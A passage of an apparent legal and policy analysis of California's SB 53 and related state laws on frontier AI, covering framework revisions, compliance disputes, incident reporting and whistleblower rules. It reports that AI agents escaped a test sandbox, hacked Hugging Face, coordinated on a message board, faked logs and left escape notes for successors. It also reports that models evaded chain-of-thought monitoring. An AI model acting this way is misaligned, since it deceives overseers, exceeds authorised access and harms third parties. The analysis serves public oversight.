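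The sources don't support the claim that state law made Anthropic weaken its policy. If anything, they suggest that the state laws were too weak to prevent it. Anthropic argues that stopping alone isn't viable for a company, and SB 53 never requires its rivals to stop. The law may still have made the rewrite easier, because once Anthropic had a separate document for legal purposes, it could change the voluntary one without worrying much about compliance. The rewrite came eight weeks after the law took effect, which is consistent with this possibility, but nothing in Anthropic's explanation confirms it.

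Anthropic says that its Risk Reports grew out of a report on its safeguards that it produced in May 2025, before SB 53 passed. But Williams and Freund observe that the information in them looks broadly consistent with the risk summaries that companies must send to California, normally every three months, and with the reports that the European Code expects. California receives its summaries confidentially, whereas Anthropic publishes the Risk Reports with redactions. Anthropic doesn't say that SB 53 encouraged it to publish them, but if the law did, it led to more openness than it required.

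There is less evidence that companies have changed their conduct. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards through all the revisions. In April 2026, it announced that it had met two of its Roadmap goals by launching some ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. It had set those goals under its voluntary policy, and SB 53 does not require either of them.

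OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. In September it shelved the release because its own tests showed that the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Competition would have pushed OpenAI towards release.

Incidents involving AI models may have made OpenAI more cautious. Ziosi and co-authors note that in the year after SB 53 passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. A test result that might have seemed theoretical in 2024 would have looked more serious after these incidents.

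State law could have played a part as well. In its statutory framework, OpenAI lists loss of control as a risk and promises not to release a model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. If OpenAI's staff judged that GPT-6.1 Astra's remaining risk was too high, releasing it would have violated the framework and exposed the company to a penalty in California. But the penalty is tiny for a company of OpenAI's size, and the Preparedness Framework already required adequate safeguards before some releases, so OpenAI might well have made the same decision without the law. An internal record showing that the statutory framework changed somebody's mind would be much better evidence, but SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish one.

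## When does breaking a published promise break the law?

Breaking a promise violates SB 53 if the promise is in the company's statutory framework and is clear enough for the state to prove that the company didn't keep it. In February 2026 and again in September, the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of such a violation. OpenAI denied it both times.

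### The legal test

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "implement" and "comply with" the framework it publishes. The text does not require the attorney general to show that anyone was hurt or that the company meant to break its own rules. If a company writes that it will run a test before every release and then skips it once, it has broken the law even if the model turns out to be harmless. The lack of harm would affect only the size of the penalty, which depends on how severe the violation was.

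SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, except those that a company made in good faith and that were "reasonable under the circumstances". A statement has to meet both conditions, so a sincere but careless one isn't protected. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the exception among the late amendments that narrowed the bill.

| Rule | Who must obey it | Good-faith exception |
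| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the published framework | Large frontier developers | **No** |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it | All frontier developers | Yes |
| Make no materially false statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Yes |

Under the California Legislature's wording, the exception applies only to the rules on statements. Suppose a company's framework promises "outside" testing, and its staff reasonably think that tests by a sister company count, so they announce that the company has followed its framework. If a court later decides that "outside" meant independent, the exception would probably protect the announcement, but the company would still have failed to do the testing it promised.

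New York and Illinois repeat the duty to follow the framework, and New York's ban on false statements is very close to California's.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework. However, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached High but couldn't rule it out, because the model had passed the warning thresholds on all three cybersecurity tests.

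That framework requires OpenAI to have safeguards against misalignment before its staff make large-scale use of a model rated High in cybersecurity. Misalignment means behaviour that a model's developers didn't intend, such as deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) describes those safeguards as due before deployment and reports that the Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have them. Since the rule concerns internal use, the alleged violation could have begun before any customer saw the model.

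OpenAI's own system card supports much of the accusation. It describes a large-scale system for monitoring internal use of Codex, which suggests staff used Codex widely. The monitoring was asynchronous, so it could flag bad behaviour afterwards but not stop it. OpenAI admitted that this wouldn't be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks", the document in which staff have to show that safeguards work.

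That left the question of whether the framework required the safeguards at all. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment at High capability needed them. It said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't demonstrated such autonomy and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

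### Which reading is better?

OpenAI's reading makes sense as a safety policy. A model that is good at hacking but loses track of its plan after ten minutes probably can't copy itself out of the company's network. If the danger requires both abilities, it is reasonable to require the safeguards only for models that have both.

But OpenAI hadn't made that condition clear in the framework. In April 2025, ten months before the dispute, AI Lab Watch interpreted the rule as the Midas Project later did. Its summary said the rule required misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment of any model at High in cybersecurity, though it qualified this with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said after the release that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

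OpenAI's reading also depends on long-range autonomy, which it couldn't measure well. In 2025, OpenAI had listed this ability as a subject for research, without a threshold. In the system card, it admitted that it still had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for the ability and relied on substitute tests. For cybersecurity, OpenAI treated the model as High because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, it might well have needed the safeguards even on its own reading.

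Some evidence in the system card also points towards autonomy. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, found that the model kept making progress on hard cybersecurity tasks after "tens of hours of analysis". Government experts were directing the work, so the finding doesn't prove that the model could have continued alone, but it gives some reason to be less confident than OpenAI.

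The Midas Project has the better argument on the text, but the state might not easily win a case. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, and applying that rule here would hurt OpenAI. But a framework isn't a contract, and SB 53 doesn't explain how to interpret a framework. A judge might instead give weight to a company's explanation of its own technical document.

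There was also some doubt about whether the Preparedness Framework was legally binding, because OpenAI didn't publish its separate Frontier Governance Framework until May. But it would have been risky for OpenAI to argue that the Preparedness Framework wasn't binding. SB 53 had required a published framework since 1 January, so the company would have had to point to another document or admit that it didn't have one.

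A claim that OpenAI had made false statements would probably be weaker. OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards", which a reader might take to mean all of them. But OpenAI disclosed its interpretation of the rule and the weakness of its monitoring in the same document, so it would be hard to show that it was hiding the problem.

OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the autonomy condition to the rule before it started using the model widely. SB 53 would have allowed the change as long as OpenAI published and justified it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

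### The rule about Critical models

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. Johnston returned to the February dispute. He said a model that had hacked another company on its own clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now.

The attack also raised the question of whether the models had reached Critical, the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it specified adequate safeguards. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, Nolan (2026) quotes several specialists who thought they had. Johnston agreed that this was the plain reading but pointed out a possible defence. One route to Critical requires a model to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack may not have included the most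 severe kind, such as one that gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's specific questions about the rating and said it was conducting a review.

By then the legal position had also changed. In February, Fortune described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding, but in July the same reporter called the Preparedness Framework voluntary. Between the two articles, OpenAI had named the Frontier Governance Framework as its statutory framework, which contains no express promise to halt development. So even if everyone had agreed that the models were Critical, the state would have found it harder to penalise OpenAI for continuing to develop them.

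### The missing risk tiers

The September accusation was about the new document, the Frontier Governance Framework. Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, a Romanian report that relays one by Fortune, lists the framework's four risk categories: cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The Midas Project said that OpenAI should have given each new model a tier from one to three in each category, but had published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

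OpenAI replied that it complied with the law and published its results in system cards and safety frameworks. It had evaluated these models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the basis of its approach to the most serious risks. For example, it had rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity.

That answer works fairly well for cyberattacks, because the Critical threshold and Tier 3 describe almost the same abilities, so a reader who knows that Astra is Critical can work out the tier. It works poorly for loss of control. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework doesn't evaluate that risk separately, so readers have no rating to convert into a tier.

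The Frontier Governance Framework doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. OpenAI writes that it uses tiers to estimate risks "where appropriate and practicable", and that most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory". OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation. But it writes, with no such qualification, that it reviews the tiers for each category when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

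The accusation is stronger under SB 53 than under the framework alone. A large developer's transparency report must summarise the risk assessments it carried out under its statutory framework, along with their results. If OpenAI gave Astra a tier for loss of control, it arguably should have included that tier in the results. If it never considered the tiers for that risk, it seems to have skipped a step in its own framework. OpenAI could still argue that it considered them, that the exploratory tiers didn't produce a rating, and that its system card was an adequate summary. The public documents don't show which of these happened.

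The missing rating matters because OpenAI published evidence that bears on it. One sign of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade a variety of checks, including monitoring of its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions, largely when testers told them to try. Outsiders could use this to argue that Astra belongs in at least Tier 2. OpenAI might answer that Astra evaded monitoring only in limited tests and was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. Without a published tier, nobody outside the company knows which conclusion it reached.

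The Midas Project overstated one part of its case when it said that, without the tiers, outsiders couldn't tell whether Astra had the safeguards the framework required for its level of risk. The framework doesn't assign particular safeguards to particular tiers. OpenAI promises only "appropriate" ones, so publishing the tiers wouldn't have given outsiders a definite list to check.

### Complaints against other developers

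The Midas Project has made similar complaints about Google and xAI, which Gallagher describes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher works for the group, so the paper gives the accuser's side.

Google promised in its framework to evaluate a model again after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a new version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so that model's existing evaluations applied. It later said its further tests had confirmed that the release was safe.

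Google published a separate model card seven days later, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model, and that for seven days the public had only its predecessor's evaluation. The inference is plausible, but the timing doesn't prove it. Google may also have kept its promise to evaluate the model, since it says it ran more tests. The complaint is stronger as a criticism of how little Google published.

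xAI had set itself a number. In August 2025 it dropped its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but it did promise not to deploy a model that lied more than 50 per cent of the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that losing control of a model is arguably a greater risk when it acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

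This happened before SB 53 took effect, so the state couldn't have penalised it. Under the current law, a promise like xAI's would make a much simpler case than OpenAI's rule on misalignment safeguards, because the attorney general could compare two published numbers. A company could still claim an unwritten exception, as xAI did, but it would have to explain why a rule about deploying models didn't cover a model it had deployed.

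### What an accuser can do next

In each of these disputes, the accusers could name a model and a promise that the company had apparently broken. They needed the published frameworks to do that, and in February they also needed OpenAI's admission about its monitoring.

The Midas Project has little power to pursue its accusation. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalty, and the group has no right to see the evidence that might settle the matter, such as OpenAI's internal judgement about autonomy. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to answer a complaint, and his office told Fortune in February that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Gallagher adds that no independent body can resolve such a dispute before a model is released.

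The attorney general can also use other laws, since SB 53 leaves them in place. When he sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on public nuisance law and a ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### Does legal liability make promises vaguer?

A lawyer who studied these disputes would probably advise a company to promise less. A company that sets a 50 per cent limit can be shown to have broken it at 71.9 per cent, while one that promises "appropriate" safeguards can defend almost anything it does. SB 53 allows both specific and vague promises, so a vague one is legally safer.

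OpenAI's two frameworks fit this argument quite well. The Preparedness Framework attaches a particular kind of safeguard to a High cybersecurity rating, which led to the February dispute. The Frontier Governance Framework, published less than four months later, describes the equivalent tier in similar words but attaches no particular safeguard to it. The Midas Project couldn't make its February accusation under the new text. Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic's compliance framework, saying it has risk tiers but no binding safeguards.

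But companies were writing vague frameworks before they faced any penalty. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) submitted *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* on the day Newsom signed SB 53. AI Lab Watch had called the same framework "underspecified" and not much of a commitment in April 2025. xAI also softened several of its promises that August.

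Competition can also make companies reluctant to bind themselves. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, said the policy created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, because admitting to them could force a costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. The policy was voluntary, so a precise promise can put pressure on a company even when no court can enforce it.

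The small penalty weakens the argument about liability. Gallagher says that a $1 million fine does little to deter a company valued at $730 billion. If so, the fine alone seems unlikely to make the company rewrite its safety policy. But a lawsuit could also bring bad publicity and force a company to hand over internal documents, and lawyers may be drafting with those risks in mind.

OpenAI's legal document is vaguer than the Preparedness Framework on some points but more specific on loss of control, for which it includes tiers that the framework lacked. The Midas Project based much of its September accusation on those tiers. SB 53 and the European Code both cover loss of control, so regulation is probably part of the reason OpenAI included them.

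On balance, liability probably encourages companies to keep firm commitments out of their statutory frameworks, but the evidence comes from two companies and doesn't isolate the law's effect. The next version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework may offer a better test. OpenAI promised in February to clarify the rule on misalignment safeguards and was still preparing a new version in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Outsiders will be able to check the rule more easily if OpenAI adds the autonomy condition along with a measurable threshold. If it adds the condition alone, it will have resolved the February dispute in its own favor by rewriting the promise, and outsiders will have less to check.

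## What do the states learn about incidents and risks inside companies?

State officials should learn more about AI companies than the public does, because all three laws require developers to send the state confidential reports of critical safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from using their models internally. California and Illinois also protect some employees who report dangers. But when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, California officials concluded that SB 53 didn't require a report. The public heard about the attack first from Hugging Face and later from OpenAI.

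### What each state requires

A company could report an incident to California in one paragraph. The enacted text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025) requires the report to give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Incident reports** | | | |
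| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Same | Same |
| To whom | Cal OES | DIGIT | The emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred | Same as New York |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| What the public may see | Anonymized yearly report, from January 2027 | Anonymized yearly report, from January 2028 | Anonymized yearly report, from January 2029 |
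| **Internal-use summaries** | | | |
| Who must report | Large frontier developers | Same | Same |
| To whom | Cal OES | DIGIT | The emergency management agency |
| Schedule | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or another schedule DIGIT accepts | Every three months, or another schedule the agency accepts |
| What the public may see | No publication required | Same | Same |
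| **Employee disclosures** | | | |
| Whom the law protects | Staff responsible for the risk of incidents | No provision | Same as California |

The New York and Illinois deadlines are stricter than California's partly because they start running earlier. New York's can start as soon as the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry. If engineers reasonably believed on 4 March that a model had caused an injury, and confirmed it on 20 March, New York's deadline would be 7 March. In California, the company could argue that it "discovered" the incident only on 20 March, which would make the deadline 4 April.

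In Illinois the report also goes straight to the attorney general, who can sue, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. New York's DIGIT only has to consider passing a report to the attorney general. Cal OES may share reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but doesn't have to.

California and New York both exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from their public-records laws, so a journalist can't get them by filing a request. The exemption is sensible because a report might describe a weakness that the company hasn't fixed yet. The California legislature wrote that publishing such details could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident.

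The public will instead get a yearly report from Cal OES containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents the office has reviewed. The report may contain very little detail, because only a few companies train frontier models and almost any detail about an incident could identify the company involved. The safest way to keep companies anonymous would be to publish only the number of incidents.

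California could also end up knowing less than it does now. If Cal OES decides that a federal reporting rule is at least roughly as strict as the state's, a developer may follow the federal rule instead, even if that rule doesn't require it to send anything to California. New York allows a similar substitution but requires the developer to send DIGIT a copy of the federal report.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

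SB 53's definition covers four kinds of event:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

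Under these rules, a developer that loses control of a model has to report it if one person breaks an arm as a result. Oddly, the developer probably doesn't have to report it if the model causes $900 million of damage but injures nobody, unless the model also deceived the developer.

SB 53 makes large developers publish how they protect their unreleased weights, but they don't have to tell California about a theft until someone is injured as a result. This is true even if a foreign government copies the weights of the world's most capable model.

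The statute's whistleblower rules use their own definition of a critical safety incident, which covers property damage from stolen weights. The text gives no reason for the narrower definition in the reporting rule.

Only the deception clause can require a report before anyone has been hurt. Illinois copied all four parts of the definition, so its 72-hour deadline will apply to the same events.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

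OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks while it measured how well they could hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped their isolated test environment, reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the test answers, and broke into its systems. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that around 1,200 agents found a message board where they could communicate, and that 700 joined the attack.

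The clauses on stolen weights and loss of control require a death or injury, and the published accounts describe neither. Those clauses therefore don't apply, even though OpenAI had lost control of its models.

The clause on catastrophic risk comes closer to covering the attack. SB 53's list of dangerous conduct includes both an unsupervised cyberattack and a model's escape from its developer, so this was the right kind of event. But it was far too small, since nothing in the published accounts suggests that it reached the clause's threshold of harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. John Lindsay of OpenAI told legislators that the company had found no evidence of broad access to Hugging Face's customer data, according to the hearing transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026).

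I think most judges would follow the natural meaning of the clause, which is that a risk of catastrophe materialises when the catastrophe happens. A lawyer might argue that smaller harms also count, because the clause refers to "harm" from a catastrophic risk without setting a minimum. An attack that could have cost $1 billion but only cost $20 million would then qualify, though I think most judges would find this reading strained.

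The deception clause is difficult to apply to this case. The statute excludes deception only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", where "this behavior" means deception aimed at the developer's own controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. The exclusion is thus narrower than KQED's report that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

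There is also evidence of deception. According to Mission Local, an independent investigation by METR found that the agents left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like an attempt to defeat monitoring.

OpenAI's best answer would probably be that hackers routinely cover their tracks, so a test of hacking also tests concealment. This is convincing for deception aimed at the test's intended targets, but less so for deception involving the logs that OpenAI relied on to monitor its own agents.

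The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 doesn't define the baseline for that increase. OpenAI called the attack "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted by the law firm Faegre Drinker, which would help the state's argument. But an unprecedented attack doesn't necessarily make one that causes a billion dollars in damage more likely. On the public evidence, OpenAI arguably had to report the attack, though it would have had a reasonable defence if it didn't.

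### What the state said, and what it may have known

Cal OES disagreed. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told the legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. METR's findings came out later that month, so Snow may not have known about the faked logs. In September a spokesperson for the office said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, but it doesn't settle whether the deception clause covered this incident.

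Snow's statement also leaves open whether OpenAI told Cal OES anyway, since a company can volunteer a report that the law doesn't require. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but didn't name them. At the hearing, Lindsay said he couldn't give "a categorical legal or policy classification" of the attack until OpenAI finished its investigation, and offered to follow up with the committee.

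The hearing showed how little information legislators had. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said the law left "gaping holes" because a serious cyberattack might do less than $1 billion in damage. She slightly misdescribed the rule on loss of control, which requires only one injury, not 50, but her main point was right, because a very serious attack that hurts nobody can still fall outside that rule.

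Anyone, including Hugging Face, could have filed their own report. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal that takes confidential reports from developers and the public. Cal OES must review the developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

### How long the public waited

The attack on Hugging Face took place on 11 July, according to *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien). Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models were responsible.

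| Incident | When it happened | When it became public | Delay | Who brought it to light |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | 5 days; 10 days | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July | Up to about four months | Anthropic |
| Agents hijack a German website | May 2026 | 4 September (OpenAI's role) | Three to four months | Reuters |

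The news site Forkast blames OpenAI's ten-day delay on a culture of voluntary disclosure. That seems unfair, because OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the company's discovery of its own role to 20 July, one day before the announcement. If SB 53 had covered the attack, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to send Cal OES a report, and the public would have had no right to read it.

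The more serious delay may have come earlier. Mission Local reports that OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. A group of state attorneys general wrote to the company on 3 August about press reports of several internal "red flags" before the attack. The essay *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes one case in which an agent had written notes for its successors on how to get out of OpenAI's systems. It is still unclear how much OpenAI understood at the time, partly because the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem.

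After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests and found three in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems. It then halted the testing and notified the organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that an outside testing partner had left internet access open by mistake, and that the models hadn't broken out of anything. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that the tests dated back to April.

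SB 53 probably wouldn't have required a report of these breaches either. Guru described no injuries and no deception of Anthropic, and one of the models involved wasn't a frontier model. California encourages but doesn't require developers to report incidents with less powerful models.

OpenAI's public disclosure also led Anthropic to check its own logs, which a confidential report might not have done. If OpenAI had told only Cal OES, the office could have passed the report to other parts of government, but SB 53 doesn't expressly let it warn other developers.

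The German case took longer to become public. Autonomous agents hijacked a website in May, and Reuters connected the agents to OpenAI in early September, according to Mission Local. The same article reports that Meta's systems had also gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and that SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents. State law therefore seems to have played no direct part in making them public.

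Three cases are too few to support an average, and they are probably not typical. The delay can be measured only after an incident becomes public, so the table omits incidents that companies never noticed or kept quiet. KQED likewise noted in July that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others didn't show that their models had never escaped.

### Would a wider definition help?

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. It also asked for stronger security throughout a model's development, to stop models from getting around a company's internal controls.

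Monitoring would fix a weakness in reporting deadlines, which don't start running until the developer notices the incident. Under a 15-day rule, or even a 72-hour one, Anthropic's reporting period for the April tests would have started only when it searched its logs in July.

But the words Engadget quotes would require companies to watch for such incidents and don't mention reporting them. OpenAI's definition is also fairly narrow and might not cover an agent that defaced a website without touching confidential information. That could matter for an incident like the German one.

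Hugging Face's chief executive had asked on 3 August for a simpler rule that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This would probably be more useful to the victims of an attack, who need to know whose agents broke in and may never learn that from a confidential report to the state.

A wider definition would also produce more reports, many of them trivial. AI agents often misbehave in tests, and an office that received thousands of reports a month might miss a serious one. According to Ziosi and co-authors, California has to decide early how to triage incident information. A rule limited to unauthorised access to someone else's systems would avoid most of this problem, and it would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

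### Summaries of risk from internal use

In principle, the state could learn of a risk much earlier from the internal-use summaries than from an incident report. A large frontier developer must send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, so officials might hear about a dangerous model months before its release.

The word "any" limits what the states learn, because this provision doesn't itself require a developer to assess anything. A company that makes no assessment has nothing to summarise. But its framework has to describe how it assesses internal risks, and it has to follow that framework, so it can't easily avoid assessments altogether. It can still decide how often to make them and what they cover.

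SB 53 doesn't define internal use either. Engineers who write the company's software with a model are clearly using it, but a company that runs a model through a hacking test could argue that it is evaluating the model rather than using it. This distinction matters in practice because the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test.

Suppose a company assessed its catastrophic risk in April, detected agents behaving strangely in May, and sent its summary to Cal OES at the end of June. It might reasonably have updated the assessment and reported the behaviour. It might also have treated the behaviour as a minor technical fault that didn't change the catastrophic risk, and the summary could then leave it out. OpenAI was in roughly this position in 2026, and the public cannot know what its summaries contained.

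The law also requires Cal OES to do little with the summaries beyond protecting them and limiting access to staff with a "specific need to know". It expressly requires the office to review developers' incident reports, but not the summaries. The clause that lets the office share incident reports with the legislature and the federal government doesn't mention the summaries, and the office doesn't have to include them in its yearly report.

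New York's rules for these summaries are better than California's. DIGIT can share the summaries with other government bodies, and a developer needs its agreement to depart from the three-month schedule. In California, a developer can set any "reasonable" schedule by telling Cal OES in writing.

Cal OES can still read the summaries carefully, and it has been gaining some of the expertise to do so. Michael Chen, who co-wrote the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, now works there. But a summary contains only what the company chose to include, and SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the full assessment. An official worried by a summary might have to ask the company to share more voluntarily or refer the matter to the attorney general.

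### Employees who report dangers

Employees can tell the state what a company leaves out of its reports. SB 53 protects "covered employees", defined as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague in a similar role who has the authority to investigate or fix the problem.

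SB 53 protects employees who make a disclosure if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53 itself. The company can't retaliate or use a contract to prevent the disclosure. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for disclosures, update the employee monthly on any investigation, and tell their officers and directors, other than any the employee has accused, about the disclosures every quarter.

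Covered employees can bring their own lawsuits to enforce these protections (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). This makes the protections stronger than most of SB 53, which relies on the attorney general for enforcement.

Suppose a company dismisses a safety researcher a month after she contacts the attorney general. She must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by the more demanding standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can order temporary relief while the case continues and make the company pay her legal fees if she wins.

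The main criticism of the whistleblower protections is that too few people qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. CalMatters' bill history confirms the narrower eligibility, showing that the amendments changed "an employee" of a large developer to "a covered employee". The California Legislature dates the amendments to 5 September 2025, about a week before the Senate's final vote.

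An engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents would probably not be covered if she reported an agent leaving escape instructions for its successors, even though she might be the first to notice it. A colleague who works on safety would be covered if he reported the same thing.

The engineer has some protection under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's existing general whistleblower law. SB 53 expressly preserves the right of employees it doesn't cover to use that law to report violations of SB 53. But section 1102.5 protects people who report illegal conduct, and SB 53 lets companies write most of their own safety rules. If the company's framework allowed what the engineer saw, the conduct may have been dangerous without being illegal. A covered employee could still report the danger under SB 53, while the engineer would have a much weaker claim.

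The same amendments also extended the ban on retaliation to smaller frontier developers and let covered employees use the internal channel to report any violation of SB 53, whereas the earlier text had mentioned only false or misleading statements. These additions make "illusion" too strong a word, though ordinary employees did lose protection.

Senator Wiener has defended the final bill in general terms, telling KQED that he had worked hard with Governor Newsom to produce something "meaningful and impactful" that the governor would sign. That explains why he might have accepted amendments, but his statement doesn't address the complaint about who lost protection.

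SB 53's whistleblower rules have another gap, which may be accidental. Cal OES receives the incident reports, but the rules don't list it as a recipient of protected disclosures. A covered employee who used the office's public portal would have to rely on other law for protection, so reporting to the attorney general is safer. Because SB 53's new protections apply only to disclosures to particular people, they also don't cover statements to the press or public protests, such as the 2026 letter in which more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies called for slower development, or an Anthropic researcher's public resignation over safety in September.

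Illinois will protect the same category of employee from January 2027 and let them use its attorney general's workplace rights hotline.

As of December 2026, no use of California's new protections appears to have become public. This is weak evidence that nobody has used them, because employees' reports are exempt from public-records requests and worried employees have good reasons to stay anonymous. From January 2027, the attorney general must produce an anonymized report each year on the disclosures his office has reviewed, which may show whether there have been any.

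## Has any state enforced the laws?

No penalty, lawsuit or formal finding under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws aren't in force yet. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents, but he used much older consumer protection and public nuisance laws, not SB 53.

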